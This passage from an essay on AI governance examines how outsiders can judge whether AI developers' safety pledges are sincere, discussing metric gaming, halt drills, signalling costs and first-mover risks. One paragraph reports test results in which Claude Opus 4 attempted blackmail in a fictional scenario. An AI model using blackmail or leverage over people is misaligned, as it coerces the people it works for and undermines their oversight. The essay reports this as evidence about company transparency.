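The test would have raised doubts about Anthropic's pledge long before the company withdrew it, because anyone could see that the board could change the policy. That is encouraging, but picking the right question is easy once the answer is known. The agreements with OpenAI's assessors will be a fairer trial. Judging by the answers so far, OpenAI will withhold much of the evidence for any serious finding. If OpenAI instead publishes damaging evidence in full and gives the assessors more access next time, the test's prediction will have been too pessimistic.

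### Gaming, unused powers and publicity

Companies can learn to pass any published test. A developer could name an executive with little influence, have that person halt a small training run that nobody needed, and announce that its stopping procedure had worked. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats as important both how hard a signal of good intentions is to fake and how its meaning shifts as people respond to bad incentives. In the Bayesian example, if 40 insincere companies rather than 10 sign the contract because lawyers have found harmless wording for it, the probability that a signatory is sincere drops from 86% to 60%.

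Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game their numbers as soon as those numbers have consequences. They want an outside supervisor to keep the raw logs and publish any change in how a company calculates its numbers. It would also help to ask who opposed a halt and what was lost by it, because a halt that nobody resisted is poor evidence of the power to impose one.

Bad measures can also do harm. Surgeons judged by their death rates may refuse the sickest patients, and a developer praised for having few incidents has a reason to stop looking for them. A better measure is the number of decisions a company changed after they were challenged, though the company could inflate that number with trivial challenges.

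An unused power may still deter, so it is fair to object that the last question makes it look suspicious. But outsiders can look for smaller interventions. Bank supervisors, for example, send many warnings for each licence they withdraw, and a bank that gets a warning usually knows it could lose its licence.

Even frequent warnings don't prove that a supervisor will use its strongest power. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss regulator FINMA, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A drill would be better evidence. A developer could let an outsider order an unannounced halt to a real training run, and publish how long the staff took to comply. The drill would take a few hours of computing time and show whether the people with the power to stop a run know how to use it.

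Acts that hurt a company can also be good marketing. In May 2025 Anthropic published test results in which its model Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in a fictional scenario. The results brought alarming headlines, but they also strengthened Anthropic's reputation for honesty, which helps it sell to cautious businesses. To judge a company's sincerity, outsiders should subtract the commercial benefit of such an act from the harm it does to the company, though they can rarely do this precisely. Fortune (2025) suggested the openness might backfire by leading other companies to disclose less, to avoid a similar reaction. The month before Anthropic published its results, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests, because it did not consider the model a frontier one.

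A company's motive for an act matters less if the act limits what the company can do later. An outsider with the power to halt a training run can use that power whether the company granted it out of conviction or for publicity. Patell and Guest similarly distinguish acts that reveal a state's intentions from acts that change its options. For accountability, acts that change a company's options are usually worth more, because the limits they set can survive new leaders and a bad financial year.

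OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 showed that it was willing to stop at that time, but left the next decision entirely to the company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Toner called the pause a positive sign and possibly a guide for handling future safety concerns. She argued that companies need to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. Axios added that there was no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would do so.

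### The cost of going first

A company that binds itself alone may fall behind less careful rivals, as Anthropic argued when it withdrew its pledge to pause. The objection is serious because an act can signal sincerity only if sincere companies are willing to do it, and even they won't make a promise that would ruin any company that kept it.

Governments can also make it harder for a company to keep its commitments. On 5 June 2026, a US national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), some experts saw this as a response to Anthropic's legal battle with the Pentagon. A developer that kept such limits after the directive would give strong evidence that it meant them, but it could also lose one of its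 largest customers to a competitor that has no such limits.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an outsider's power to stop training or a release should take effect only when an agreed number of laboratories have signed up, as many treaties do. This would protect the first company to sign, but it makes early signatures weaker evidence of sincerity. If the agreement needs four companies and only one other seems interested, an insincere company can sign with little risk of being bound. The signature that brings the agreement into force is much stronger evidence, because that company knows it will be bound the same day.

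Competition also doesn't excuse poor answers to most of the test. Without slowing its research, a developer can say who is able to stop a training run, let its staff talk to assessors under confidentiality, and announce in advance when it intends to loosen a rule. It might reasonably refuse to let an outsider halt its training while its rivals carry on, but competition doesn't justify keeping the terms of an evaluator's contract secret.
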